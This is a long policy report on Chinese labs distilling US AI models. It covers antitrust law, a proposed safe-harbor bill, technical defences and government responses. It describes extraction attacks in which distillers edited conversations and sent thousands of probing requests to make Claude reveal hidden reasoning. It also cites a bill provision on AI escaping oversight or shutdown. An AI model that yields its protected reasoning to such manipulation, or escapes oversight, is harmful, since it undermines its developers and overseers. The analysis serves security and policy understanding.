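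Meserole's testimony is better evidence of what the members' lawyers were willing to approve than of what the law forbids. For example, a discussion of how to protect a model's hidden reasoning would probably pass the case-by-case test if it covered only technical methods. His members also stood to gain from a change in the law. Schnabel and Crane acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries, as well as antitrust law, may limit cooperation, and a company that does not want to help a rival could cite legal advice as the reason.

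### The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act

On July 23, 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105). Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 9914, with eight co-sponsors from both parties.

The bill applies only to cooperation against certain risks. It covers AI that could:

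- fall into the hands of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or of an entity that one of them controls, through theft or distillation that seriously threatens national security;
- substantially help someone build or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- seriously disrupt critical infrastructure;
- escape effective oversight or shutdown;
- improve itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these dangers;
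- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The definition of unauthorised access includes "systematic querying or automated extraction" designed to distil a model's capabilities. The provision on theft and distillation may not cover every Chinese developer. Moonshot, for example, is a private company, and a court might want evidence that the Chinese government owns, controls or directs it. A company could instead rely on the unauthorised access provision, arguing that distilling a model's hacking skills creates a substantial risk that somebody will build a cyber weapon, whoever controls the distiller. That argument would not work for a campaign that collected only customer service dialogue.

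The bill would protect two kinds of cooperation. Companies could exchange information or assistance related to a covered risk, including software, data and staff. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of an AI model. Before doing so, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. They would not need the department's approval, and the bill sets no waiting period. The department would have to keep the notice confidential, so customers and competitors might never learn of the agreement.

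A company facing an antitrust suit would be protected only if it proved that it had probably acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk. Under the bill's definition, no more than an insubstantial part of the action could serve other purposes. This could be hard for the Forum's members to prove, because their warnings about distillation protect their revenue as well as national security. A court would have to decide whether the commercial benefit was a separate purpose or just a side effect.

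A company that received information would also need reasonable internal controls to limit the use of that information for other purposes. The Forum's list of permitted uses might be a starting point, but it would not be enough on its own.

The Justice Department could ask a court to stop cooperation that violated antitrust law. If the companies proved their good faith and purpose, the department would have to show that their actions were likely to increase AI security risks overall; harm to competition would not be enough. Other plaintiffs could still sue over conduct outside the exemption.

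Some of these provisions are weaker than those in an amendment Latta drafted in June for the annual defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have required notice to the FTC as well as the Justice Department. Either agency could have ended the protection by determining that companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July bill left out the FTC's role and that ground for removing protection.

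The amendment seems not to have got into the House's defence bill, which passed by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). Latta introduced his separate bill at about the same time. In the Senate, Schiff and Banks had submitted an amendment to the defence bill on July 13, according to the Congressional Record (2026). It probably contained the same proposal, but the Senate would not consider it until a senator called it up.

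Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. The word "sought" in the headline suggests that the exemption did not survive. A month later, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared the House's bill with a version that only a Senate committee had approved, so lawmakers still had time to add an exemption.

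In late August, FastDemocracy's page on the separate bill, H.R. 9914 (2026), listed no action after the House sent it to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it since. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Five cases under present law and under the bill

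The table shows how competition law would likely treat five things companies might do about distillation. No court has ruled on any of them in this setting.

| What the companies do | Present law | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange a list of proxy addresses | Probably legal | Protected if the purpose is to address a covered risk |
| Exchange hashed prompts | Probably legal | Protected on the same condition |
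| Agree on prices | Illegal in itself | Sponsors say it stays illegal |
| Agree to refuse a customer | Risky, and possibly illegal in itself | Sponsors say it stays illegal, but the text is less clear |
| Agree to delay a release | Risky, and possibly illegal in itself | Protected after notice to the Justice Department |

If Anthropic sends Google the network addresses of a proxy service that distillers use, neither company learns the other's prices or plans, and Google can check its own traffic before it acts. This resembles the cement makers' exchange. A legitimate reseller might sue if it lost accounts because of a false match, but it would have to show harm to competition, not just to itself. The legal risk would rise if the companies had also agreed to close every account on the list, because the exchange would then be part of a boycott.

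The 2015 Act does not authorise companies to exchange customer lists or information about future competitive plans. The new bill omits both exclusions but keeps the one for price and cost information. This would make it easier to share a list of suspect accounts, which is a kind of customer list. It would also remove a clear barrier to sharing information about ordinary customers, leaving courts to rely on the exclusive-purpose test.

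Hashed prompts reveal less commercial information than addresses, unless the hashed text is a fragment short enough to guess. A company could reduce its legal risk by sharing hashes only of prompts it has already linked to a copying campaign.

The law is clearest on prices. If the companies agreed on a minimum price for long answers to make copying more expensive, that would be price-fixing, even if their only aim was to stop distillation. Each company may raise its own prices without consulting the others. Exchanging confidential price information without agreeing on prices would fall under the case-by-case test, but it would be hard to justify, because a company doesn't need its rivals' prices to recognise a distiller.

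Jointly refusing to serve a customer would most resemble the dress designers' boycott. Courts have since softened the rule and now treat a boycott as illegal in itself mainly when the participants dominate a market or control something the excluded company needs to compete. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could meet that description if they jointly cut off a startup that builds its product on their models. They would have a better defence if they cut off a distiller who had used false names and stolen payment cards. But they have little need to take the risk, because each company can close a distiller's accounts on its own once it has the evidence.

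Delaying a release is different because one company cannot always achieve the same result by acting alone. If several companies have models of similar ability, a distiller needs access to only one, so a company that limits access to its own model may lose customers without stopping the copying. Schnabel and Crane argue that this makes coordination necessary, but they acknowledge that courts might treat such coordination as an agreement to restrict output, which can be illegal in itself.

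Companies could not easily defend a delay by saying it made the public safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this kind of argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price. The society feared low bids would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, and left that judgement to Congress. By passing the bill, Congress would make that judgement for delays that address a covered risk.

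The bill is less clear about price-fixing and boycotts than a summary from the office of Senator Adam Schiff, one of its sponsors, which lists both under "What Stays Illegal". The bill denies protection to price-fixing, boycotts and the division of markets, but only under the provision on exchanging information. The exclusions do not mention the provision on coordinated delays, which also protects agreements to limit the use of AI. Companies could argue that a joint refusal to serve certain customers is such a limit. They would still have to notify the Justice Department and prove that the agreement's only purpose is security, and a court might well reject the argument. Congress could remove the doubt by applying the exclusions to both provisions.

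### Whether the companies need a safe harbor

The main argument for the bill is that companies are uncertain what the law lets them share. Schnabel and Crane argue that a security researcher who finds a problem should be able to call a counterpart at another company the same day, but that lawyers cannot approve the call quickly when its legality depends on the facts of each case. Startups may not have enough lawyers to consider the question. The agencies could reassure companies about how they intend to enforce the law, as they did in 2014, but private plaintiffs could still sue. An act of Congress would give companies a defence against those suits too.

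Both authors advocate for the bill as well as analyze it, though this does not make their account of the law wrong. They developed a version of the proposal in 2025 through the Law Reform Institute, which Schnabel leads, and the institute advised the bill's sponsors. Their article discloses this.

The bill also has supporters outside the AI industry. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), a press release from Senator Jim Banks's office, includes endorsements from Health-ISAC, the health sector's centre for sharing warnings, and from Google. In the same release, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that companies with legal protection would "lose the excuse for staying silent". If they still withheld information, that would suggest rivalry is the real obstacle.

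The main objection is that companies could use security as cover for collusion. A warning about distillation can reveal how heavily customers use a rival's product and which features attract them. An agreement to delay a release can reveal much more, including when each company expects its next model to be ready. A company that is behind schedule would benefit from persuading the leader to wait, and could describe the delay as a precaution. Because the notice would be confidential, outsiders would have little evidence to challenge that description.

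Antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce mostly shared this concern. Most opposed a special exemption, but many welcomed guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. However, the Chamber asked them about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, not about sharing evidence of copying.

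Most of the public criticism in the autumn was aimed at the proposed antitrust exemption. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development and an antitrust exemption to allow it. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Ferguson gave this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* suggests that others in the administration agreed with him. Hanley and Rao dismissed the companies' request as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

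These objections apply directly to the bill's provision on coordinated delays but much less to the one on exchanging information, because a list of network addresses does little to help companies keep prices high or products off the market.

Smaller competitors have more reason to worry about information exchange. The bill would protect them if they shared warnings, but it would not require the Forum's members to include them in the exchange. Members might also share suspicions about a small American company that trains on their models' answers, and each might then close that company's accounts. The bill's focus on national security should rule out many such cases, but the company would have to discover why it had lost access before it could object.

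Under existing law, companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it would challenge a planned arrangement, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Schnabel and Crane object that the answers often take months. That is too long to wait before sending a single warning, but acceptable when setting up a permanent channel. The Forum spent a year negotiating its agreement, and one letter could cover many later exchanges. The department gave electricity companies such a letter in 2000 for a plan to share information about computer security. A letter would not bind private plaintiffs, but it would make a company's lawyers more comfortable.

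Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing routes leave AI companies more room than the debate suggests. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that state governments could permit cooperation on AI safety. Under a doctrine from 1943, federal antitrust law does not prevent a state from replacing competition with regulation, provided the state adopts a clear policy and actively supervises the companies. Supervision would address some of the fears about collusion, but the state would need officials who understood the technology well enough to provide it.

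Congress could also protect the exchange of information without protecting coordinated delays. That would meet most of the need Meserole described for a clear right to discuss distillation, and it would avoid the most serious risk to competition. It would not help companies that wanted to delay their models together. In their case, a public decision by a regulator would be easier to challenge than a confidential notice.

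## What a company can do with a warning

A company that receives a warning has to decide what to do about the accounts that match it. In the earlier hypothetical example, a rival's indicators matched 870 suspicious accounts, about 300 of which belonged to innocent customers. Asking all 870 for identification would annoy those 300 customers, while deliberately giving all 870 poor answers could ruin the innocent customers' work. More harmful measures therefore need much better evidence. Each company also has to make its own decision, because an agreement among rivals to refuse the same customer could break competition law.

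### Watching accounts and checking identities

The mildest response is to leave an account open and record what it does, so that investigators have time to connect it to others. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and then act against the whole group, which it considers more effective than banning them one at a time.

The distiller keeps collecting answers while the company watches. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so one more day of observation at that rate would have let it collect about twenty times as many answers as DeepSeek was accused of collecting in the whole February case. Innocent customers keep their service but lose some privacy if investigators read their conversations. The traffic Anthropic examined included passwords and personal data from customers whose requests DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly forwarded.

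The company can next ask customers to verify their identity. Anthropic can require this when its systems detect signs of resale, or of use from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that do not comply. In February, it had already tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because fraudsters exploited these routes most. Honest customers who use these routes may find the checks hardest to pass, since a new startup has few documents to show. With a warning, a company can spare most of them by checking only the accounts that match it.

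Identity checks work best against invented customers. Proxy services also use stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. The real owner of a stolen key would pass the check. A reseller could also pay somebody in a permitted country to pass the check in their own name.

### Limits, bans and where the campaign goes next

Limiting the number of requests each account can send makes copying more expensive but doesn't stop it. A distiller who wants a million answers in ten days needs 1,000 accounts if each can send 100 requests a day, and 2,000 if the company halves the limit. Whether the added expense matters depends on the price of a false account. The limit also affects honest businesses, since one with a single account and a large job reaches it immediately.

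When Anthropic is confident that requests belong to a copying campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts that sent them. Distillers prepare for bans by using many accounts. Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool of accounts after Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent ones. Zhipu rotated through 273 accounts in ten days. A ban can also cut off a legitimate customer whose API key was stolen, if the company closes the customer's account instead of cancelling the key.

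A block may also send the distiller to a competitor. When Fable's safeguards thwarted Zhipu's attempt to extract computer-security skills, Anthropic saw Zhipu's employees switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

Suppose a distiller wants 6 million answers and can collect 200,000 a day from any of three providers, A, B and C. It uses one provider at a time and moves on when that provider bans it. A provider needs 15 days to find the campaign on its own, but only three after a useful warning. The table shows how many answers, in millions, the distiller collects.

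| Who receives A's warning | From A | From B | From C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| B and C | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| B only | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 6.0 |

Without a warning, the distiller reaches its target after 30 days and never needs C. If A warns both competitors, the distiller runs out of providers after 21 days with 70% of its target. If A warns only B, the distiller gets the rest from C and still finishes on day 30, so in this example a single provider outside the channel cancels the whole benefit of the warning.

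The example assumes that the warning still works after the distiller has opened new accounts. It also treats the three models as equally useful. If C's model is much weaker, the distiller still gets its 6 million answers but learns less from them, so A's warning to B has helped.

### Hiding the model's reasoning

A company can also reduce what a distiller learns from each answer. Anthropic now shows customers summaries of Claude's reasoning, and OpenAI does the same for its reasoning models. Every customer gets the summaries, so this measure does not depend on identifying distillers correctly, but it also gives legitimate customers less information. For example, a programmer who wants to know why a model changed a piece of code has less reasoning to check.

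Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, so Anthropic's API returns a coded reference to that reasoning instead of the text. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to make Claude turn saved references back into the full reasoning. Distillers also edit earlier parts of a conversation to trick Claude into revealing its thinking. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which stops new API accounts from making such edits. This also limits new customers who edit conversations for honest reasons, such as shortening a long one.

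These defences have to withstand many attempts. One developer, which Anthropic did not name, sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract its reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the developer built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

A summary of a model's reasoning may contain enough to train on, even if nobody can get the full reasoning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, had a weak model expand summaries into approximate reasoning, which they used to train a small student model. The student at first did worse than one trained on the full reasoning, but the gap almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. The result was similar with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, for which the researchers had also obtained the full reasoning to compare.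 The study used only small students and mathematical tasks, so the result may not apply to a large model learning to write software over many steps.

Javaheri and colleagues argue that a company could make reconstruction harder only by leaving out information that customers want. Omitting steps from a proof frustrates a mathematician as much as a distiller. They make an exception for sensitive fields, where a company may reasonably accept that drawback. Fable's safeguards drove Zhipu away, but they also restrict what honest security researchers can ask.

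### Making answers poor training data

Some researchers are trying to make models give answers that help a customer but make bad training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for choosing each token as the model writes. Several next tokens are usually acceptable, and the method favours those that would do the most harm to a student model trained on the answers.

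The model's owner does not know which student the distiller will train, so it uses a small open model, the proxy, in its place. Let $\phi$ be the proxy's parameters and $q_\phi(v)$ the probability it gives to token $v$ at the current position. Let $\ell(\phi)$ be its loss on a task the owner wants to protect, such as a set of mathematics problems. A small step of training on $v$ changes that loss by approximately

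$$\ell\big(\phi+\eta\nabla\ln q_\phi(v)\big)-\ell(\phi)\approx\eta\,\big\langle\nabla\ell(\phi),\,\nabla\ln q_\phi(v)\big\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step, and $\nabla$ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The angle brackets are an inner product, which is positive when two directions are roughly similar. When this product is positive, learning to write $v$ makes the proxy worse at mathematics.

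Calculating this separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. But the inner product is the same in either order, so Savani and colleagues turn the calculation around. They move the proxy slightly in the direction $g=\nabla\ell(\phi)$, which makes it worse at the task, and measure how the probability of each token changes:

$$\hat\Delta(v)=\frac{\ln q_{\phi+\epsilon g}(v)-\ln q_\phi(v)}{\epsilon}$$

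where $\epsilon$ is a small number. A token gets a high score if the damaged proxy is more likely to write it than the original. The owner calculates $g$ only once. After that, one run of each version of the proxy gives the scores for all tokens at a position. The teacher then chooses its next token with probability

$$\tilde p(v)\propto p(v)^{1/\tau}\,e^{\lambda\hat\Delta(v)}$$

where $p(v)$ is the teacher's normal probability. The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. With $\lambda=0$ the teacher writes normally.

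The weather example from earlier shows the effect. The scores below are invented, and $\tau$ is 1.

| Word | Normal probability | Harm score | With $\lambda=0.2$ | With $\lambda=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.60 | −1.5 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| mild | 0.30 | +1.0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| wet | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

At the weaker setting, the teacher model still outputs "sunny" most often, and a customer would notice no change. At the stronger setting, it usually forecasts mild weather, although it assigns sun twice the probability. Customers then receive the same wrong forecast that the student model learns.

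Savani and colleagues found the same conflict in experiments with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student from a different family than the proxy. When the teacher's answers left the student worse than it had been before copying, the teacher could still solve about 70% of the test problems. Making the teacher's choices more random also spoiled the student, but only after the teacher's own accuracy had fallen to 20%. The method is therefore much better than adding randomness, but the loss of accuracy is still large for a company that sells correct answers. Later researchers reported a 20% drop in the teacher's accuracy for a drop of about 40% in the student's.

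### How well the altered answers hold up

In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, those later researchers (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reran the experiment with a slightly more determined distiller. Antidistillation sampling often leaves repetitive passages in the teacher's answers. Deleting these passages was enough to make copying help the student again at every setting that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. At the weaker settings, doubling the number of requests recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

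The extra requests are hard to prevent because honest customers need them too. If a model is right 70% of the time, a customer who can recognise a correct answer needs about 1.4 attempts per problem on average. At the stronger settings, a distiller who made only that many attempts still recovered almost everything. Libon and colleagues found that the defence weakened further if the API let customers partly control how an answer begins. Anthropic has removed that feature from its recent models, but DeepSeek still offers it.

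Reinforcement learning undoes more of the damage. Javaheri and colleagues trained students on answers altered at three strengths, which cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings did almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers, and better than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting, which also ruined the teacher's performance, did lasting harm to the student. The altered answers probably still gave the student a useful starting point for reinforcement learning.

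A developer that can afford to train a competitive model can also afford reinforcement learning, so tests of distillation defences that stop after copying overstate the protection. Javaheri and colleagues found no earlier study that had continued its tests into reinforcement learning.

Other methods try to reduce the harm to customers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows that antidistillation sampling can produce a correct answer after reasoning that mixes languages or contains meaningless fragments, and proposes a method that produces cleaner text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of the reasoning so that the distiller is less likely to notice. It treats the defence as a form of data poisoning, the practice of slipping harmful examples into another developer's training set. Hiding the changes makes them harder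 for a distiller to remove, but honest customers are also less likely to notice them.

Rewriting an answer after the model has finished it may be gentler. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the teacher's reasoning. They reported that this weakened students considerably while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. The rewriting could also embed a watermark, which they detected in students with almost no false alarms. The watermark may be the more useful result, because it could provide evidence of copying even if the student learned well.

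*DistillGuard* (2026) tests a separate model that paraphrases answers, lightly or heavily, to hide the teacher model's exact style. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) also targets style, on the theory that student models gain much of their reasoning ability by imitating how a teacher writes. How well either defense works depends on how much students gain from the wording, since a paraphrase that keeps every step of a solution still shows a student how to solve the problem.

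Where an API reveals token probabilities, the owner can alter those instead. A customer who asks a multiple-choice question mainly wants the right option, but the probabilities of the wrong options also show a student which mistakes the teacher considered plausible. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) measures this extra information as

$$I(Z;X\mid Y)$$

the conditional mutual information between the teacher's raw scores $Z$ and the question $X$, given the correct answer $Y$. It is zero if the scores reveal nothing about the question beyond what the correct answer already does. The method learns a transformation of the scores that reduces this quantity without losing accuracy. Most closed models no longer reveal their probabilities, so few companies need it.

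Javaheri and colleagues recommend more effort to recognise sets of related requests. This would also help against distillers who want grades rather than reasoning, but existing systems seem to recognise most campaigns only afterwards. A rival's description of a prompt could speed up recognition without changing the answers other customers get.

### Changing answers without telling the customer

A company could alter its answers only for accounts it suspects of copying its model. American security agencies recommended in September that companies subtly change their responses to suspected distillers, MeriTalk reported.

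The main advantage of giving a distiller poor answers instead of banning it is that it may not realize it has been found. A banned distiller knows, and opens a new account. One that receives poor answers may keep paying for them for weeks. When it discovers the problem, it may also have to discard good data because it cannot tell when the answers changed. Most other customers continue to get the model's best answers.

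The secrecy also makes mistakes much worse. A customer who loses an account by mistake can complain or go to a competitor, but one who receives subtly wrong answers may build software on them or conclude that the model is bad. Researchers are especially at risk, because a university group that tests a model's safety sends thousands of similar prompts automatically and asks for full reasoning, which looks a lot like distillation. If the company alters the answers, the group may publish false results about the model, and nobody outside the company could tell why.

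A shared warning could spread this harm. If three companies accept the same mistaken suspicion and silently alter their answers, a researcher who compares their models would find problems in all three and might take the agreement as confirmation of the finding. The harm can also reach people who use a student model trained on the altered answers, such as a Chinese hospital that has not broken any company's terms.

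Anthropic promised in February to develop countermeasures "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". A measure it had not disclosed became public soon afterwards. Citing an analysis of leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Libon and colleagues report that the company's API inserted descriptions of nonexistent tools into users' sessions. A distiller that recorded such a session would also collect the false descriptions. Honest programmers also received them, with no notice in the session.

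Silent changes are easiest to justify when several kinds of evidence point to a distiller and the company changes only the displayed reasoning, leaving final answers correct. Even then, the changes would mislead a researcher who studies how models reason. A company could reduce the risk by stating in its terms that it may alter responses, recording each change and letting an outside auditor examine the records. A general notice in the terms would not tell a distiller which of its accounts the company had found.

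### Releasing a new model to trusted partners first

Staged release is hardest on ordinary customers, who have to wait while the company offers the model to a small number of partners whose identity it has checked. With only a few hundred known customers, the company can watch each one closely, and a proxy service can't hide among thousands of unknown customers.

Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, two models it had not released to the public. This is encouraging, but a company can report only the attempts it notices, and distillers had other strong models to copy, such as Opus 4.6 and 4.7, from which Alibaba collected its answers. Restricting access also protects a model less if somebody steals a partner's key, and the protection largely ends when the company releases the model publicly.

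The delay can still help, because a Chinese developer that gets access six months later also finishes its student model later, by which time the American company may have a better model. But restricting access also gives the chosen partners an advantage over their own competitors and prevents independent researchers from examining one of the most capable systems in use. A rival's warning helps only a little here, mainly in checking whether an applicant has links to a known proxy service.

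### Taking a copier to court

As of early December 2026, none of the three companies appears to have sued a Chinese developer over distillation. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits when it made its accusations in February, and later coverage does not seem to mention any.

Breach of contract is the simplest claim, because the copying breaks all three companies' terms. But the person who accepted the terms may be a reseller or an invented customer. A developer that buys recorded conversations from a data vendor, as SenseTime allegedly did, may have no contract with the model's owner. The owner would also have to show how much the copying cost it, which depends on the unsettled question of how much distillation helps. If it won, it would still need to collect the money, and the United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments. *AI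 Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the developers presumably knew they were breaking the terms and went ahead because the expected cost was trivial.

The main American computer-access law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, applies more clearly to some campaigns than to others. Using a stolen key is close to what Congress meant to prohibit. The case against a customer who has a valid account but misuses the answers is weaker, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the Act does not cover people who merely misuse information they are allowed to obtain. Banning the customer can strengthen the case. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against a company that kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP address, although breaking Facebook's terms would not have been enough by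 itself.

Microsoft used this law in December 2024 to sue a group that had used stolen customer keys to reach OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud and sell access to others. The court let Microsoft seize a website. The group helped its customers make prohibited images rather than training data, but the case suggests that a company may get further by suing a proxy service with property in the United States than by suing a developer in China.

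A trade secret is information that has value because its owner keeps it secret. Claude's ordinary answers hardly qualify individually, since Anthropic sells them. Its hidden reasoning is a better candidate, especially if somebody obtained it by trickery. IAPS suggests that a model's capabilities as a whole might also count, but calls this a novel interpretation. An appeals court accepted a similar idea in 2020. It ruled that a company could have stolen a trade secret by using a program to collect millions of insurance quotes, even though anybody could look up a single quote for free. A distiller would reply that studying a product it has bought is lawful reverse engineering.

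Copyright is the weakest claim. American law protects only works with a human author, and a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that a machine cannot be an author. Even if some of a model's answers contain enough human work to qualify, AI companies' terms generally give the customer any rights in them, sometimes only if the customer follows the rest of the terms.

On September 29, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit decided that ROSS Intelligence had no right to train a rival legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service. ROSS had copied a competitor's material to build a substitute, much as the American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing. The ruling may be of limited help to those companies because it concerned "fair use", an exception that matters only when somebody owns a copyright, and human editors had written Westlaw's summaries.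 The court also distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI, so it left open how the exception applies to models like Claude.

The American companies would also have to be careful about what they argued, because they defend their own training on books and articles as fair use. A court that accepted a broad rule against training on other people's text could apply that rule to them.

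## What the US government added, and how China answered

A company can close accounts used to copy its models, but it cannot punish a developer in China and has few ways to learn what happens inside one. The US government has spies, diplomats and sanctions. In 2026 it publicly accused Chinese developers of copying American models, advised American companies on defences and restricted the developers' access to computing power. It was slower to help the companies warn each other, although it had promised a centre to do this before it made public policy on the dispute.

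### The federal sharing centre

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Its purpose, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, was to spread "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure. It would be the first such centre for a technology rather than an industry. The Department of Homeland Security was to create it with the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber director.

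The centre could fill two gaps in the Frontier Model Forum's channel for sharing information about distillation. AI companies could use the centre to brief federal agencies, and developers outside the Forum, such as xAI, could join it.

The administration does not appear to have opened the centre by December 2026. In February Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, the cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security, told reporters that he had no timeline and that agencies were still reviewing a draft plan. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quotes him describing an "ongoing policy dialogue". He wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not later feel it needed a parallel group. But by February the Forum's members had been sharing information under their own agreement for almost a year.

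Some in the field doubted that a new centre was necessary. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, argued for using the existing ones in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. It had an interest in the outcome, but a new centre would need time to win the trust of companies that already share warnings elsewhere.

In July the White House started a different group, which brings together AI developers and providers of essential services. Members tell each other about software flaws that advanced AI systems have found, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). That may protect a hospital from hackers, but it doesn't obviously help a company whose model somebody is copying. By November CISA seemed to have lost influence. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that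 the agency was missing from public discussions of the president's AI task force.

### The White House memorandum of April 2026

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, sent the heads of federal agencies a memorandum on adversarial distillation (NSTM-4). He accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns against American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The accusation closely resembled what Anthropic and OpenAI had alleged in February. The memorandum cited no specific companies, as Defense One (2026) noted, so readers could not tell how much of the accusation came from the government's own intelligence and how much from the companies.

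Kratsios wrote that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", Asia Times reported, but they can match it on selected tests at a lower cost, according to the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* quotes his warning that developers should have little confidence in models built on "such fragile foundations". He may have meant that better defences would cut off those developers' supply of answers. But American agencies later advised companies to alter the answers they give distillers, which would make the warning literally true.

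In the memorandum, the government committed to sharing information with AI companies about the campaigns and the people behind them, helping the companies coordinate their defences, developing good practice with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

The main public result on information sharing was an advisory in September, though there may be more in private. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence, energy and intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies, in part to protect models from "malicious distillation attacks". The agencies could offer threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, joint security exercises and research that companies cannot do alone. The deadline passed in the autumn. The memorandum does not require the agencies to announce the partnerships, and they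 probably prefer not to disclose what they know about Chinese developers.

The government did least on coordination between companies, although this was largely within its power. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, by a member of the Law Reform Institute, urged the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue antitrust guidance on cooperation between companies, and experts were still recommending such guidance in November. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warned that the legal protection for sharing ordinary cybersecurity alerts would expire on September 30 unless Congress acted.

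The State Department was the first to act on accountability. On April 24 it reportedly told its embassies to warn other governments about copying by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It also sent Beijing a formal message. A White House memorandum issued the day before had not named any companies.

In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) judged the commitments reasonable but weak, comparing them to measures that had failed to stop two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft. He criticized the memorandum for omitting restrictions on chip exports, which he considered Washington's most effective tool. He suggested the omission was political, since Trump was due to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, about three weeks later and a quarrel over chips might have upset the meeting.

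### The advisory of September 2026

The advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on September 8 went much further, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) called the advisory the government's most detailed public account of the copying.

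The agencies' list includes StepFun, which Anthropic's report of the same month did not, and omits Xiaomi and SenseTime, which that report accused. This could mean that the government has its own sources, or that other American companies reported StepFun. The agencies also give only a vague total of "millions of exchanges/requests", while Anthropic alone attributed about 190 million to five developers, including exchanges that only served the developers' customers.

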